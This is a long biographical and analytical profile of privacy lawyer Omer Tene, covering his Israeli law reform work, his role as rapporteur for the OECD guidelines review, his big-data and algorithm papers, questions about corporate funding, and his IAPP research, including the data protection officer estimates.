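# Omer Tene: a career in privacy law, from Israeli law professor to IAPP executive and Goodwin partner

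## Who is Omer Tene, and what did he do in Israel and for the OECD?

Omer Tene is an Israeli-trained lawyer who advises companies on how they may handle personal information. He is a partner in the Boston office of Goodwin, an American law firm. Goodwin's *A Look Ahead at Digital Policy in 2026 With Omer Tene* (2026), the notice of a podcast interview, lists data protection, artificial intelligence and cybersecurity among his subjects. Before joining Goodwin, he taught law in Israel, served an expert group at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and ran research at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), which trains and certifies people who work on privacy.

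### Privacy law and its enforcers

Privacy law, which Europeans usually call data protection, governs how organisations may collect, use, share and keep information about people. It applies only to "personal data", which the OECD has defined since 1980 as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable individual". A shopping list can therefore be covered just as a medical file can, if someone can tie it to a person. Most duties fall on the "data controller", the organisation that decides what happens to the data. A firm that only handles data on the controller's behalf, such as a payroll company, is a "processor".

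*Privacy Law's Midlife Crisis*, Tene's 2013 article for the Ohio State Law Journal, compares the two main models of privacy enforcement. In the European Union, a 1995 directive created a network of national data protection authorities, public bodies dedicated to enforcing privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in May 2018, kept these authorities. The United States had no such agency when Tene wrote. Congress had passed separate statutes for health records, credit reports, children's data and video rentals, and the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and antitrust agency, policed much of the rest under a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Tene thought this was a weak basis for enforcement. The ban on deception applies when a company breaks its own privacy policy, but a company can largely avoid that by writing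 the policy broadly.

### From mergers to data protection

Tene came to privacy law late. Goodwin lists an LLB (1994) and an LLM (1996) from Tel Aviv University, an LLM (1998) and a JSD, or research doctorate in law (2000), from New York University, and an MBA (2000) from INSEAD, the business school at Fontainebleau. The Information Privacy Summer Institute's 2019 profile, *Omer Tene*, replaces the JSD with a JD, the ordinary American first degree in law, apparently by mistake.

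He clerked for Eliyahu Winograd at the Tel Aviv District Court, worked on mergers and acquisitions as an associate at Debevoise & Plimpton in New York, and then moved to the Paris office of Fried Frank. Goodwin gives no dates for the clerkship or for his time at either firm.

Tene described the change in 2024 on a podcast run by the privacy consultancy Red Clover Advisors. Around 2003, by his rough recollection, he was working in Paris when he answered an advertisement in *The Economist* for someone to lead a data protection think tank in London. He had no background in the subject ("I didn't even know what it was"), but it sounded close to technology, and as an Israeli he felt left out of the high-tech sector that drove his country's economy. He did not name the think tank, but it was almost certainly the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, where, according to Stanford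 Center for Internet and Society's *Omer Tene*, he was a senior research fellow and directed the Data Protection Group.

It was a good time to enter the field without credentials, because hardly anyone had them. Companies that relied on data, including IBM and the advertising firm DoubleClick, were then appointing their first chief privacy officers, and Tene remembered everyone in the field being a generalist.

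### Teaching and law reform in Israel

He returned from London to Israel and taught for "almost a decade" at the College of Management School of Law in Rishon LeZion. A lecturer could not yet hold a post based on privacy alone, so his main course was corporate law and he pursued privacy as research. His bylines list him as an associate professor in 2010 and vice dean by 2013.

It is harder to establish when he gave up the post. Future of Privacy Forum's *Omer Tene*, a profile on the Washington think tank's site, describes him as a Goodwin partner who is "also an Associate Professor" at the college, and the Stanford page also lists him in the post. Israel Technology Policy Institute's *Omer Tene*, written while he worked at the IAPP, describes him as "on leave of absence". Goodwin describes the professorship as a past job, which is probably right, because Tene himself spoke of it in 2024 as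 finished, and the Future of Privacy Forum's current profile repeats, nearly word for word, an older version from when he still ran his own consultancy.

That consultancy was Tene & Associates. Its clients ranged from start-ups to very large multinationals, and he advised them on acquisitions, new products, clinical trials and transferring data between countries. He also advised the Israeli government and the country's data protection authority, and the Minister of Justice appointed him to the National Privacy Protection Council. He therefore advised both the regulator and companies it supervised. Such overlaps are common in a small field, and his profiles list them openly. The overlap is still relevant to his proposals for lighter paperwork, because his clients were among those who had to complete it.

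The forms were database registrations. Israel passed its Protection of Privacy Law in 1981, soon after the OECD issued its guidelines, according to IAPP's *Charting its own path*. The law required owners of many databases to enter them in a state register. In January 2007 a committee under Deputy Attorney General Yehoshua Schoffman, drawing on European and Canadian law, recommended reducing this duty and giving the registrar stronger enforcement powers. The same year, an amendment created a new regulator in the Ministry of Justice, the Israeli Law, Information and Technology Authority (ILITA), which absorbed the old registrar, according to a 2009 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of the EU's privacy regulators.

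Tene wrote about these changes in the trade journals as they happened. A 2007 article dealt with registration, transfers abroad and employment. The subtitle of a 2009 article, "Reduce Bureaucracy; Increase Accountability", matches the Schoffman committee's proposal that organisations file less in advance and take more responsibility for what they do with the data. Tene was close to the officials concerned, and in 2008 he co-wrote an article on the transfer of pension fund databases with Yoram Hacohen, who led ILITA by the time of the Jerusalem conference in 2010.

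A later government audit gave the best evidence for that view of registration. According to law.co.il's *State Comptroller Calls to Amend Privacy Law* (2014), the Comptroller found that a registration certificate proved little more than that the database was on the list. It did not show that the owner obeyed the law or that the data were accurate, though the public could easily think it did. The Comptroller also complained that reform was moving "at a snail's pace" seven years after the committee reported.

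Reform remained slow. A 2012 draft did not become law, and the cabinet approved another bill only in November 2021, according to *Review of the Israeli Protection of Privacy Bill Amendment 14 2021* (2021) from the Israel Technology Policy Institute, which Tene co-founded. The Knesset passed a major reform, Amendment 13, on 5 August 2024, and it took effect on 14 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Israel*. The amendment reduces the duty to register, according to the institute's *Overview of Amendment No 13* (2024). The position Tene had taken in 2009 thus became law about fifteen years later, but it would be hard to credit him with the change. The Schoffman committee had taken the same position before him, and the IAPP's account of the 2024 reform attributes it mainly to data security and a wave of cyberattacks during the war.

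In January 2011 the European Commission found that Israel gave personal data "adequate" protection, a status that lets European companies send data to a country without special safeguards. In a footnote to his Ohio State article, Tene called it "doubtful" that Israel protected privacy any better in practice than the United States or Australia, neither of which had the status.

Tene's most visible job of the period was heading the steering committee for the 32nd International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, the regulators' main annual meeting, held in Jerusalem in late October 2010. Hacohen was the host. The theme was "Privacy: Generations", and Treacy wrote in an editorial after the event that the organisers had asked delegates to consider a new generation of technologies, users and governance. Hacohen showed a video clip and asked whether the young still cared about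 privacy. According to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Live Coverage from Jerusalem* (2010), an American official urged the participants to "lay the groundwork for global privacy interoperability", meaning national rules that differ but can work together.

Tene's own article of that autumn has the same three parts as the conference theme, probably not by coincidence. In *Privacy*, which first appeared online within days of the meeting, Tene (2011) argued that the OECD guidelines and the EU directive rested on ideas from the mainframe era. In one of his cases, an advertising network gives a browser a random number and records what its user reads. Because the number has no name attached, the network can argue that it holds no personal data. Tene answered that this distinction arguably no longer mattered, since an advertiser who can follow someone everywhere often has no interest in the name.

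Removing names was also a weak protection. He cited Latanya Sweeney's finding that a ZIP code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans, and the work of two researchers who had identified "anonymous" Netflix subscribers by matching their film ratings with another website. A national register of databases also does little to control data that crosses borders. A person in one country might use a phone from a second, on a network in a third, to download an app from a fourth that stores its data in a fifth.

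### The OECD review

The OECD had already begun to review its 1980 Privacy Guidelines, the first privacy principles that governments had agreed on internationally. The guidelines are not binding, and their influence has come from legislators who copied them. Tene counted the lack of any enforcement mechanism among their weaknesses.

OECD (2013) describes the review. In June 2008, ministers meeting in Seoul asked the OECD to reassess the guidelines in light of "changing technologies, markets and user behaviour". In 2010, for the guidelines' thirtieth anniversary, the OECD held three preparatory events on their impact, the changing role of the individual and the economics of personal data. Its Working Party on Information Security and Privacy agreed terms of reference in 2011 and convened a group of volunteer experts from governments, regulators, universities, business, civil society and the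 internet's technical community. Jennifer Stoddart, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, chaired the group, and Tene was rapporteur. Through 2011 and 2012 the group discussed who should be responsible for what, when a country may stop data from leaving, and how to get organisations and regulators to act before something goes wrong.

A rapporteur records an expert group's discussions and drafts its conclusions, which gives him some say over the wording but no power to decide the text. The OECD describes Tene as a consultant, and he wrote that he "was hired" for the role. After the experts finished, the working party used their work to develop the proposed revisions to the guidelines. A more senior committee on information and communications policy approved the revisions, and the OECD Council adopted them on 11 July 2013. The OECD's account does not separate Tene's wording from anyone else's.

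The experts decided early on to update the guidelines rather than rewrite them, and they left the eight basic principles of 1980 unchanged. An organisation should limit what it collects and obtain it fairly (collection limitation), keep the data relevant and accurate (data quality), state its purposes no later than when it collects the data (purpose specification), and not use the data for anything else without consent or legal authority (use limitation). It should protect the data against loss and intrusion (security safeguards) and be open about its practices (openness). People should be able to find out what data it holds about them and challenge it (individual participation). The controller is responsible for complying with all of these principles (accountability).

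Most of the OECD's 2013 additions elaborate that last principle. The main addition is the privacy management programme, an organisation's internal system for handling personal data lawfully. Under the new text, the programme must cover all the data the organisation controls, including data it has passed to contractors. It should fit the size and sensitivity of the operation, be based on an assessment of the risks to individuals, include internal oversight and a plan for incidents, and be updated as circumstances change. The organisation must also be ready to demonstrate the programme to a regulator, even without a breach or complaint.

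Breach notification is also new. An organisation should tell the authorities about a "significant" breach, and tell the people affected if the breach is likely to harm them. The drafters did not require notice of every breach, partly because people who receive too many warnings stop reading them.

For governments, the revision added national privacy strategies, coordinated at the highest level, and privacy authorities with "the governance, resources and technical expertise necessary" to do their work. Tene pointed out that this phrase avoids the word "independence", a contentious requirement of the EU directive. He also thought the provision mostly described what already existed, since by his count Chile, Japan, Korea and Turkey were the only OECD members still without such an authority. He rated the change to the rules on cross-border data more highly. The old provision depended on whether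 the destination country protected privacy well enough, which is very hard to judge for a whole country. Under the new one, the organisation stays accountable for the data wherever they are.

Tene published two assessments of the result in 2013, and they are somewhat in tension. In a column for the IAPP, where he disclosed his part in the review, he took the shift from principles to implementation as a sign that privacy was maturing "from a set of aspirational goals into a full-fledged profession". Following the scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, he argued that people get less protection from "privacy on the books" than from "privacy on the ground", meaning what call centres, personnel departments and boards actually do. The column suited the IAPP, since one of his examples was its own training and certification.

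The Ohio State article is much less enthusiastic. There he wrote that the OECD's reform introduced useful concepts but "does not break new ground", and he faulted the reforms under way for their preoccupation with "internal organizational measures, which yield questionable benefits to individuals". A privacy management programme is clearly such a measure. The article is probably the better guide to what he thought, since in it he criticises a project he had worked on, though he could have believed both that organisations need trained staff and that the law those staff apply is out of date. He objected to what the reformers in Europe, America and the OECD had left unchanged. They kept a definition of personal data that re-identification had undermined, and they relied on consent, with which a company can "whitewash questionable data practices". They still assumed one active company and one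 passive individual, when people now posted data about themselves and their friends. European lawmakers in particular still treated data in the cloud as if it had a fixed location. He offered a research agenda and said plainly that he had no solutions.

The OECD knew some of this. Its *Privacy Expert Group Report* identifies issues that came up in the review but were not fully resolved as candidates for later study.

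The OECD began another review of the guidelines in 2018. It held expert roundtables, consulted more than 60 specialists with Stoddart again as a co-chair, and sent governments a questionnaire, which 28 adhering countries and three others answered. The OECD's *Report on the Implementation of the Recommendation of the Council* (2021) concluded that the guidelines remained an important international reference for minimum standards. All the respondents had privacy legislation and either had an enforcement authority or were setting one up. Most reported reforms in line with the 2013 additions, notably laws on breach notification. Because governments were reporting on themselves and many had other reasons to legislate, above all the GDPR, the replies are better evidence of agreement with the 2013 text than of its effect.

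The adhering countries "overwhelmingly" saw no need to revise the guidelines again for now. They wanted more guidance instead, on issues close to those Tene had complained about in 2013. They thought accountability had to grow from legal compliance into something more like responsible stewardship of data. They asked how to judge national rules that force companies to keep data inside a country, which had become more common since the revision, and what limits should apply when governments demand data from private firms. They also wanted to know how the principle of individual participation relates to newer rights, such as the right to move one's data to another service or to object to a decision made by a machine.

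## What did he write as a Stanford and Future of Privacy Forum fellow, and who funded those bodies?

Alongside his main jobs, Tene has held two outside research titles: affiliate scholar at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), and senior fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit think tank in Washington. CIS lists its affiliate scholars, who work elsewhere, on its site and reposts their articles. It listed Tene while he was teaching and consulting in Israel. A later profile by the Israel Technology Policy Institute gives both titles alongside his IAPP post, and the forum still lists him now that he is a partner at Goodwin.

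His most frequent co-author, Jules Polonetsky, runs the Future of Privacy Forum. The two also founded the Israel Technology Policy Institute, which the forum calls its affiliate and invites its own supporters to fund. They often wrote quick commentary on news such as the 2014 outcry over Facebook's experiment on its users' emotions, but three longer pieces contain most of their ideas.

### Why big data strains consent

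Big data means collecting and analysing very large data sets to find patterns that no one was looking for when the data was collected. Two rules of privacy law fit this practice badly. Data minimisation requires an organisation to collect only what it needs for its purpose and to delete the data afterwards. Consent requires the person to agree to that purpose. In *Privacy in the Age of Big Data* (2012), a short essay for the Stanford Law Review's online edition, Tene and Polonetsky argued that both rules needed loosening. They developed the argument at length in *Big Data for All* (2013).

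Their best example is a drug interaction. Russ Altman, a professor of medicine at Stanford, and his colleagues searched a US government database of side effects for symptoms an undiagnosed diabetic might report. They found these symptoms among patients who took Paxil, an antidepressant, together with Pravachol, a cholesterol drug, though neither drug raises blood sugar in this way alone. They then checked the result against Bing search logs with the users' identities removed. People who had searched for both drugs were much more likely to have searched for diabetes-related symptoms than people who had searched for only one. About a million Americans were taking both drugs.

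People who searched for "Paxil" on Bing could not have agreed to this study, because no one had thought of it yet. If Microsoft had kept only the data it needed to answer their searches, Altman would have had no logs to check.

Tene and Polonetsky also doubted that consent worked in ordinary cases. They cited estimates that reading every privacy policy a person encounters in a year would take 30 or even 76 working days. Experiments by the economist Alessandro Acquisti and his colleagues had found that people share more when a business merely makes them feel in control. People also rely on others to make useful choices. Few agree to send browser crash reports, for instance, partly because they assume that someone else will.

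Much therefore depends on the default. For organ donation, the two cited a consent rate of 85.9 per cent in Sweden, where people are donors unless they object, and 4.25 per cent in Denmark, where they have to sign up. But a default can change the number of people who count as consenting without changing the number of transplants nearly as much. According to one of their own footnotes, Austria, with a nominal consent rate of 99.9 per cent, had 20.6 transplants from dead donors per million people, while the United States, where donors must opt in, had 26.3.

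Their answer was a "risk matrix", in which policymakers weigh the value of each use of data against the risk to privacy. Where the value is high and the risk small, an organisation could go ahead even if people declined to consent. Their example was web analytics, which measures how visitors use a site. They gave no method for weighing value against risk. In one footnote they imagined an analysis of search logs that would detect an epidemic in x per cent of cases and save y lives, at a z per cent risk of identifying some users, and left the decision to policymakers.

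The two articles also treat direct marketing, behavioural advertising, data brokering and location-based services differently. The 2012 article said companies should "certainly" seek consent or offer an opt-out for these four businesses. The 2013 article instead asked whether society regards them as legitimate, "or even commendable", or as excessive intrusions, and did not explain the change.

### What people would get in return

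*Big Data for All* argues that if lawmakers loosen the established privacy principles of data minimisation and consent, they should tighten those of transparency, access and accuracy. Companies would have to give people their own data in machine-readable form and explain the criteria behind decisions about them.

European law already gave people a right to see their data, but few used it. Companies typically sent a paper copy after weeks or months of letters, identity checks and fees. When an Austrian law student tried to get his file from Facebook, newspapers around the world reported it.

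Tene and Polonetsky wanted private companies to let customers download their data and use it in other apps, as utilities do under the Green Button, an Obama administration initiative that three large Californian utilities adopted in January 2012. A smart meter records how much power a household uses and when. Under the Green Button, a customer can download this record as a file in a standard format and pass it to an app that works out when she uses the most power and where she could save. Because the format is standard, a developer can write one app for customers of every utility.

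Suppose the utility also used her readings to decide whether to demand a deposit. Under the second part of the proposal, it would have to tell her which factors it had considered, perhaps late payments and sudden jumps in consumption, but it could keep the formula that combined them secret.

The authors expected that giving people useful data would succeed where privacy notices had failed. People ignore notices because they gain nothing by reading them, but they might look at data that saves them money, and spot misuse while doing so. The authors' main evidence was the popularity of phone apps, which shows that people like services built on their data but does not show that they will police the companies holding it.

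They also dealt with several objections. They said a company that has thoroughly removed identities from its data should not restore them just to give people access. They accepted that more access points create more chances for a leak, but thought the risk worth taking, since a bank does not bar customers from their accounts to avoid losing their money. That comparison is a little generous, because much of the new risk would come from the apps, and a small software firm may not compensate people for lost data as a bank does for lost money.

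They stopped short of a right to portability, which lets people take their data to a competitor. They thought this was a matter for competition law and feared that it would deprive companies of the return on their investment in collecting and organising data. This limit seems hard to enforce, because a customer with a machine-readable file can give it to anyone, including a rival. The European Union did include a right to portability in the GDPR.

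Tene and Polonetsky argued for disclosing criteria because of the inferences companies draw from data. The retailer Target assigned its customers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on purchases such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements. The purchase records could be accurate, so a right to correct them would not have helped a woman who objected to the score. She would need to know that Target was making the inference and what data it used. Tene and Polonetsky thought companies would drop criteria they were ashamed to publish. They also placed the duty to disclose on whoever makes the decision. If an employer rejects an applicant because of a photograph on a social network, the employer, not the network, should have to explain the decision.

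This would work only if the criteria can be separated from the secret algorithm, and they wrote only that they "trust that a distinction can be drawn". That is plausible for a lender who considers eight factors, but if a score is computed from everything a customer has ever bought, the list of factors might include every product the shop sells.

Before the article appeared in April 2013, Tene promoted it in a column for the IAPP, probably written in 2012. The column must be his, since its writer describes the article as the work of Polonetsky "and I", and the article has only two authors. He complained that privacy law had become preoccupied with "accountability", meaning an organisation's internal procedures for managing data. He said this treated companies as trusted stewards ("You want privacy? Walmart or Pfizer will take care of it for you") and cut individuals out of the decisions.

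Yet in his 2013 column on the OECD review he welcomed the shift to implementation, which relies on such procedures. The IAPP published both columns, so a change of audience does not explain the difference. The occasion may explain it, since he wrote the earlier column to promote an article about individual rights and the OECD column about a project he had worked on. The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because in the earlier column he granted that accountability improves corporate governance and data security and denied only that it does much for individuals.

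### Algorithms with and without an agenda

In 2016 a news site reported that Facebook's editors had kept conservative stories out of "Trending Topics", a list that some users had thought was automatic. Facebook denied it. After that year's presidential election, critics attacked the company for failing to remove false stories. In *Taming the Golem*, Tene and Polonetsky (2017) asked whether the public wanted Facebook to filter stories or not. The title refers to the strong but literal-minded clay giant of Jewish legend, which a rabbi made to defend the Prague ghetto.

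They distinguished policy-neutral algorithms, whose designers leave the results alone, fair or not, from policy-directed algorithms, which designers build to advance a policy they have chosen. A navigation app that sends a driver the long way round to reduce congestion in the city is policy-directed, even though its aim is good. They argued that its maker should therefore tell the driver about the policy, but need not disclose the source code, which most people could not read.

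Amazon was one of their test cases. In April 2016 Bloomberg reported that the company's free same-day delivery excluded predominantly black ZIP codes, to varying degrees, in six major cities. In one city, eligible neighbourhoods surrounded the excluded ones. Amazon said that race had played no part and that it had chosen areas by their concentration of Prime members and by delivery logistics. Going by that account, Tene and Polonetsky classed the selection as policy-neutral, in that it reproduced an existing inequality without anyone setting out to create one.

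After protests from city and state leaders, Amazon publicly promised to serve every neighbourhood. The authors regarded this as a policy choice made despite the algorithm's output. If Amazon had instead quietly rewritten the software to favour poorer districts, the algorithm would have become policy-directed, and by their rule the company would have had to say so.

The obvious objection is that every algorithm embeds choices. Someone at Amazon decided that Prime membership should count. The authors accepted this premise, writing that algorithmic parameters "are never neutral". They described their two categories as the ends of a spectrum, although two pages earlier they had drawn "a bright line" between them. They answered that the objection "proves too much", because if all algorithms are equally suspect, one cannot distinguish accidental bias from deliberate manipulation, and people evidently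 care about the difference.

The answer holds as an argument for disclosure, because a driver should know that her app serves the city's goals, whatever one thinks about neutrality. It is much less convincing as a guide to who is responsible for unfair results. In the Amazon case, "neutral" means that the company was pursuing sales, which is also a goal someone chose, and a rule that counts existing subscribers favours places that already have them.

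They classed matching by the dating app Coffee Meets Bagel as policy-neutral, but this case is harder to fit. The app matched users with people of their own race even when they had ticked "no preference", because its data suggested that they preferred such matches anyway. It was therefore overriding what its users had asked for. The authors classed Google's search results as neutral and its advertisements as policy-directed, largely because users expect different things of each, which suggests that the distinction rests on users' expectations.

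How far a company should go in correcting a result depends on which of three classes the decision falls into:

- **Illegal.** American law forbids discrimination by race, gender, disability or age in credit, housing and employment. The ban should also cover an algorithm that uses a proxy, such as a postcode that stands in for race.
- **In the shadow of the law.** Some discrimination is lawful but plainly indefensible, such as a business turning away gay customers in a state that permits it. Companies should refuse to take part.
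- **Unregulated.** Price differences and targeted advertising often raise questions on which society has not made up its mind. The authors asked whether a company must send Porsche catalogues to everyone regardless of income, and doubted that it should have to correct for such differences.

Amazon's delivery map seems to belong in the unregulated class, where the authors were most reluctant to demand changes. They feared that corrections would hide social problems and replace the public's prejudices with those of Silicon Valley engineers. They also wanted critics to compare algorithms with the people they replace. In Broward County, Florida, black pupils were half as likely as white pupils to enter programmes for gifted children while schools relied on teachers and parents to refer them. A universal screening test removed the gap. This is a good argument against unchecked human discretion,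 but a standardised test is very different from a system that learns from past data and can pick up past prejudice from it.

For questions the law leaves open, they supported internal review boards, an idea they took from the law professor Ryan Calo. A small committee with varied expertise would check a company's uses of data against set principles. Tene had mocked similar accountability measures in his column about five years earlier.

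### Who paid for the research

In January 2016 Tene spoke at PrivacyCon, a research conference run by the Federal Trade Commission. Later that year The Intercept, an American news site, reported that 23 of the conference's 41 speakers had financial ties to Google and that only two of the 19 papers disclosed such a tie. It listed Tene among the speakers who had apparently never received money from Google themselves but belonged to an organisation that had. Stanford CIS stated on its website that Google's money came as unrestricted gifts with no promised results, that it avoided litigation involving Google, and that it took no corporate money for its network neutrality work. It also listed Microsoft as a funder.

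"Neither Google nor any of the other supporters has influenced my work," Tene told the site. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, worried that corporate money could affect which subjects scholars choose and what they conclude without their noticing, so a denial like Tene's cannot settle the question.

The story drew on a report from the Google Transparency Project, whose parent body received money from Google's rival Oracle and from Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates's foundation. The Intercept disclosed this and added that its own funding came from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The interests behind the report are a reason to check its figures, but they don't disprove the ties it documented.

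The Future of Privacy Forum depends on companies more openly. According to its page for corporate supporters, $25,000 buys a seat on its advisory board and access to its working groups. For $50,000 a company can also consult the staff on internal programmes or product reviews, and for $100,000 or more it gets strategic guidance from the forum's leaders. Start-ups and non-profits paid $10,000, but a newer version of the page lists $15,000.

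Foundations also contribute, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) has a section on supporters. According to the Cross-Border Requests for Data Project, an academic project, gifts from Google and Apple made the forum's support possible. The forum may also receive public money, since a Senate Commerce Committee document on it (2025) cites a National Science Foundation award for research on privacy-preserving data sharing. In *About FPF* (2022), the forum denies that it is "the policy voice of any group of companies" and says that it keeps complete control of its projects and reports.

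None of this shows that a donor shaped anything Tene wrote. Looser rules on consent would have suited the forum's corporate supporters, but free access to data and published criteria would have cost them money. *Big Data for All* credits research funds from his Israeli college. *Taming the Golem*, which defends Google's decision to leave offensive search results unedited, discloses less. Its opening note lists both authors' posts at the forum but doesn't mention that companies fund the forum.

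Tene also directly advised a company, Palantir, which sells data analysis software to governments and businesses. He served for a time on the council of outside privacy and civil liberties advisers that it set up in 2012. In February 2017, The Intercept's *How Peter Thiel’s Palantir Helped the NSA Spy on the Whole World* used documents from Edward Snowden to show that Palantir's software had helped British and American intelligence analysts work with XKEYSCORE, the National Security Agency's system for searching intercepted internet traffic. The reporter contacted the council's current and former members, and only Tene gave a substantive reply.

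He said he was unaware of "any specific relationship, agreement, or project" of the kind described. He would not comment on the American or British agency, and said he was not allowed to discuss whether Palantir's intelligence work had caused tension with the council. He said the members generally heard about new products and clients and advised on how to limit the harm to privacy and civil liberties.

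Palantir had said that members could discuss anything they learned unless it marked the information confidential, which it claimed to do rarely. Either this was one of those cases or the agreement was stricter in practice than the company suggested. His answers don't make clear whether Palantir ever told the council about its work for the spy agencies. The council was also only advisory. Eight months later, in *Taming the Golem*, he and Polonetsky wrote that corporate review bodies should be accountable to outsiders as well as to the company.

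## What did he do at the IAPP?

Tene joined the IAPP in March 2013 as vice president of research and education, and moved with his family from Israel to New England. He already sat on the association's European advisory board. He was its chief knowledge officer when he left in October 2021.

### A professional body

The IAPP, founded in 2000, is a non-profit association based in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, for the lawyers, managers and IT staff who handle privacy inside organisations. It trains them, certifies them by exam in privacy law, management or technology, holds conferences in America, Europe and Asia, and publishes news and research. In *Q&A with Privacy Expert Omer Tene*, an interview with the New Hampshire business magazine NHBR soon after Edward Snowden's disclosures, Tene put its membership at more than 15,000 in over 80 countries. More than 6,000 people held its certificates.

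The IAPP tells its members what court rulings on privacy require of them. It cannot fine a company or order it to delete data, as a regulator can, and it does not campaign as an advocacy group does. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, called for "comprehensive U.S. surveillance reform" on the day in July 2020 that Europe's top court ruled against American surveillance (*Top European Court Invalidates U.S.–E.U. Data-Transfer Agreement*, 2020).

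A news report that the Stanford Center for Internet and Society lists for Tene called the IAPP "policy-neutral", while the New York Times, in *G.D.P.R., a New Privacy Law, Makes Europe World's Leading Tech Watchdog*, called it "a trade group". Both descriptions seem fair. The association can stay neutral on a particular bill and still gain from privacy laws in general, because new duties for companies create demand for trained staff. It is also close to the companies that these laws regulate. The directors it named to its board in January 2025 included privacy officers from Google, Volkswagen and GE Healthcare (IAPP, 2025).

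### The Westin fellows

The IAPP announced Tene's appointment together with a new research post for young graduates, the Westin Fellowship. According to Pfeifle's *IAPP Launches Westin Fellowship with Omer Tene as Head*, applicants needed a recent undergraduate or graduate degree, a strong academic record and a demonstrated interest in privacy. Each fellow spent 12 paid months in Portsmouth working on research projects under Tene.

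The late scholar Alan Westin had redefined privacy as control over one's personal information. Tene credited Westin's 1972 report, *Data Banks in a Free Society*, with spurring privacy rules around the world, including the OECD guidelines. Westin also consulted for organisations, and hospital staff and insurers still relied on his work on HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Tene admired how Westin combined scholarship with consulting, as Tene had done in his own career up to then.

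"I see my role as building bridges," he said, meaning bridges between academics and practitioners, and between the United States, Europe and the rest of the world. He thought academic work on privacy was too often too abstract to use, and promised research from computer science, economics, sociology and design as well as law. (He went on writing law review articles himself.)

The fellows worked in the Westin Research Center, which Tene built up. One of their early projects was a casebook of more than 160 privacy and data security actions by the Federal Trade Commission. Companies needed it because they had to rely mainly on earlier cases to learn what the commission's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices meant. Fellows later wrote a series on the ten main operational effects of the GDPR. Tene also arranged placements for graduate students who combined a privacy curriculum with the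 IAPP's training and certification.

### Counting data protection officers

The center's parent department became best known for its estimates of how many data protection officers the GDPR would require. These officers are independent experts who advise on the law, monitor compliance and deal with the regulator. Public authorities must appoint one, and so must companies whose core activities involve large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale handling of sensitive data, such as health records. In April 2016 the IAPP estimated that at least 28,000 officers would be needed, and that autumn it raised the figure to 75,000 worldwide.

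Two of Tene's colleagues, research director Rita Heimes and publications director Sam Pfeifle, wrote *Study: GDPR's global reach to require at least 75,000 DPOs worldwide*. Using official statistics, they counted only European companies with more than 250 employees. They assumed that every company with at least 5,000 staff would need a data protection officer because of its personnel records. They assumed the same of every large company in information and communication, and of up to half of those in transport, hotels and catering, and professional services.

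| Group | Basis of the estimate | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Large non-financial companies in the EU | Different shares by size and industry | 11,790 |
| EU financial institutions | All of them | 7,226 |
| EU life insurers | All of them | 535 |
| EU public authorities | 19 million staff, 1,000 to an agency, one officer for every five agencies | About 4,000 |
| United States | 4,500 companies that had joined Safe Harbor, a data-transfer scheme defunct since 2015, doubled | 9,000 |
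| Other countries | In proportion to their trade with the EU | About 42,500 (the remainder) |

They doubled the American figure because a survey had found that only half of the companies expecting to comply with the GDPR had taken part in Safe Harbor. The United States accounted for 17.1 per cent of the EU's foreign trade, so each percentage point corresponded to about 526 officers. That rate gave China 7,568 officers and Uruguay 51. Applying it to all the EU's foreign trade and adding the European officers gives about 76,000, close to the published total.

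The last step is the weakest because trade is a poor guide to how much personal data a country's companies handle. A gas exporter, for example, may sell a great deal to Europe but hold little personal data about Europeans. By this method, Russia needed 3,068 officers and India only 1,125. The total was also presented inconsistently, as a minimum in the headline ("at least 75,000") and a maximum in the text ("as many as 75,000").

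Many of the 75,000 posts were likely to go to people the companies already employed. In a survey released at the same time, four in ten companies planned to give the role to their existing privacy chief, and another half would choose or train someone already on the staff. Fewer than one in ten expected to hire from outside. Some press coverage missed this, including ERE's *Help Wanted* (2017), on a recruitment site, which reported that companies would "need to hire" more than 75,000 people.

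In May 2019, Fennessy published the first real count in *Study: An estimated 500K organizations have registered DPOs across Europe*. She collected figures from the regulators of 12 EU countries, which had received at least 376,306 registrations. She then extrapolated to the rest of the European Economic Area from the number of businesses in each country, and estimated that about 500,000 organisations had registered DPOs. The IAPP (2019) said its earlier figure had been a significant underestimate.

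The two numbers measure different things, because several organisations can share one officer. In France, almost 52,000 organisations had registered, with fewer than 18,000 officers between them. At that ratio, half a million organisations would have about 170,000 officers. Germany, which required such officers before the GDPR, accounts for close to 200,000 of the organisations. Even without Germany, the same ratio gives roughly 100,000 officers, while the 2016 estimate was about 23,500 for the whole EU. That estimate was probably too low mainly because it left out every company with 250 employees or fewer.

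The IAPP had an interest in the result. Both 2016 articles end by recommending its certificates for the new officers, and Tene said in Stanford CIS's *GDPR will require 75,000 DPOs worldwide, study shows* that organisations would have to make sure their officers were "well qualified and trained". But the estimate turned out to be far too low, so it is hard to accuse the association of inflating demand.

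### Chief knowledge officer

Tene became chief knowledge officer in late 2017 or early 2018. Of two AdExchanger articles, *A Marketer's Guide To GDPR*, published in late 2017, still gives his old title, and *Mar Tech Preps As GDPR Looms*, published shortly before the law took effect in May 2018, gives the new one. According to Goodwin, he led the association's research, publications, programming and external affairs.

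He was also one of the people reporters called to explain privacy laws. In January 2019, when critics wondered why the GDPR had produced so few large penalties, he told AdExchanger that a reform of that size needed several months before enforcement became clear. By the law's first anniversary that May, he was asking, in a comment listed by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, "does all this activity actually deliver more privacy?" He had raised much the same doubt about internal compliance measures in 2013. In 2020 he said that the GDPR's protections work only if regulators make violators "feel it".

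During the pandemic, governments considered phone apps that would record who had been near an infected person. Tene warned Newsweek about "function creep", the spread of a technology beyond its original purpose, and pointed to surveillance systems that had outlasted the emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (Stanford CIS, *Contact-Tracing Apps Could Become Permanent Once the Pandemic Is Over*). He also told a reporter that the apps would not work without frequent and widespread testing.

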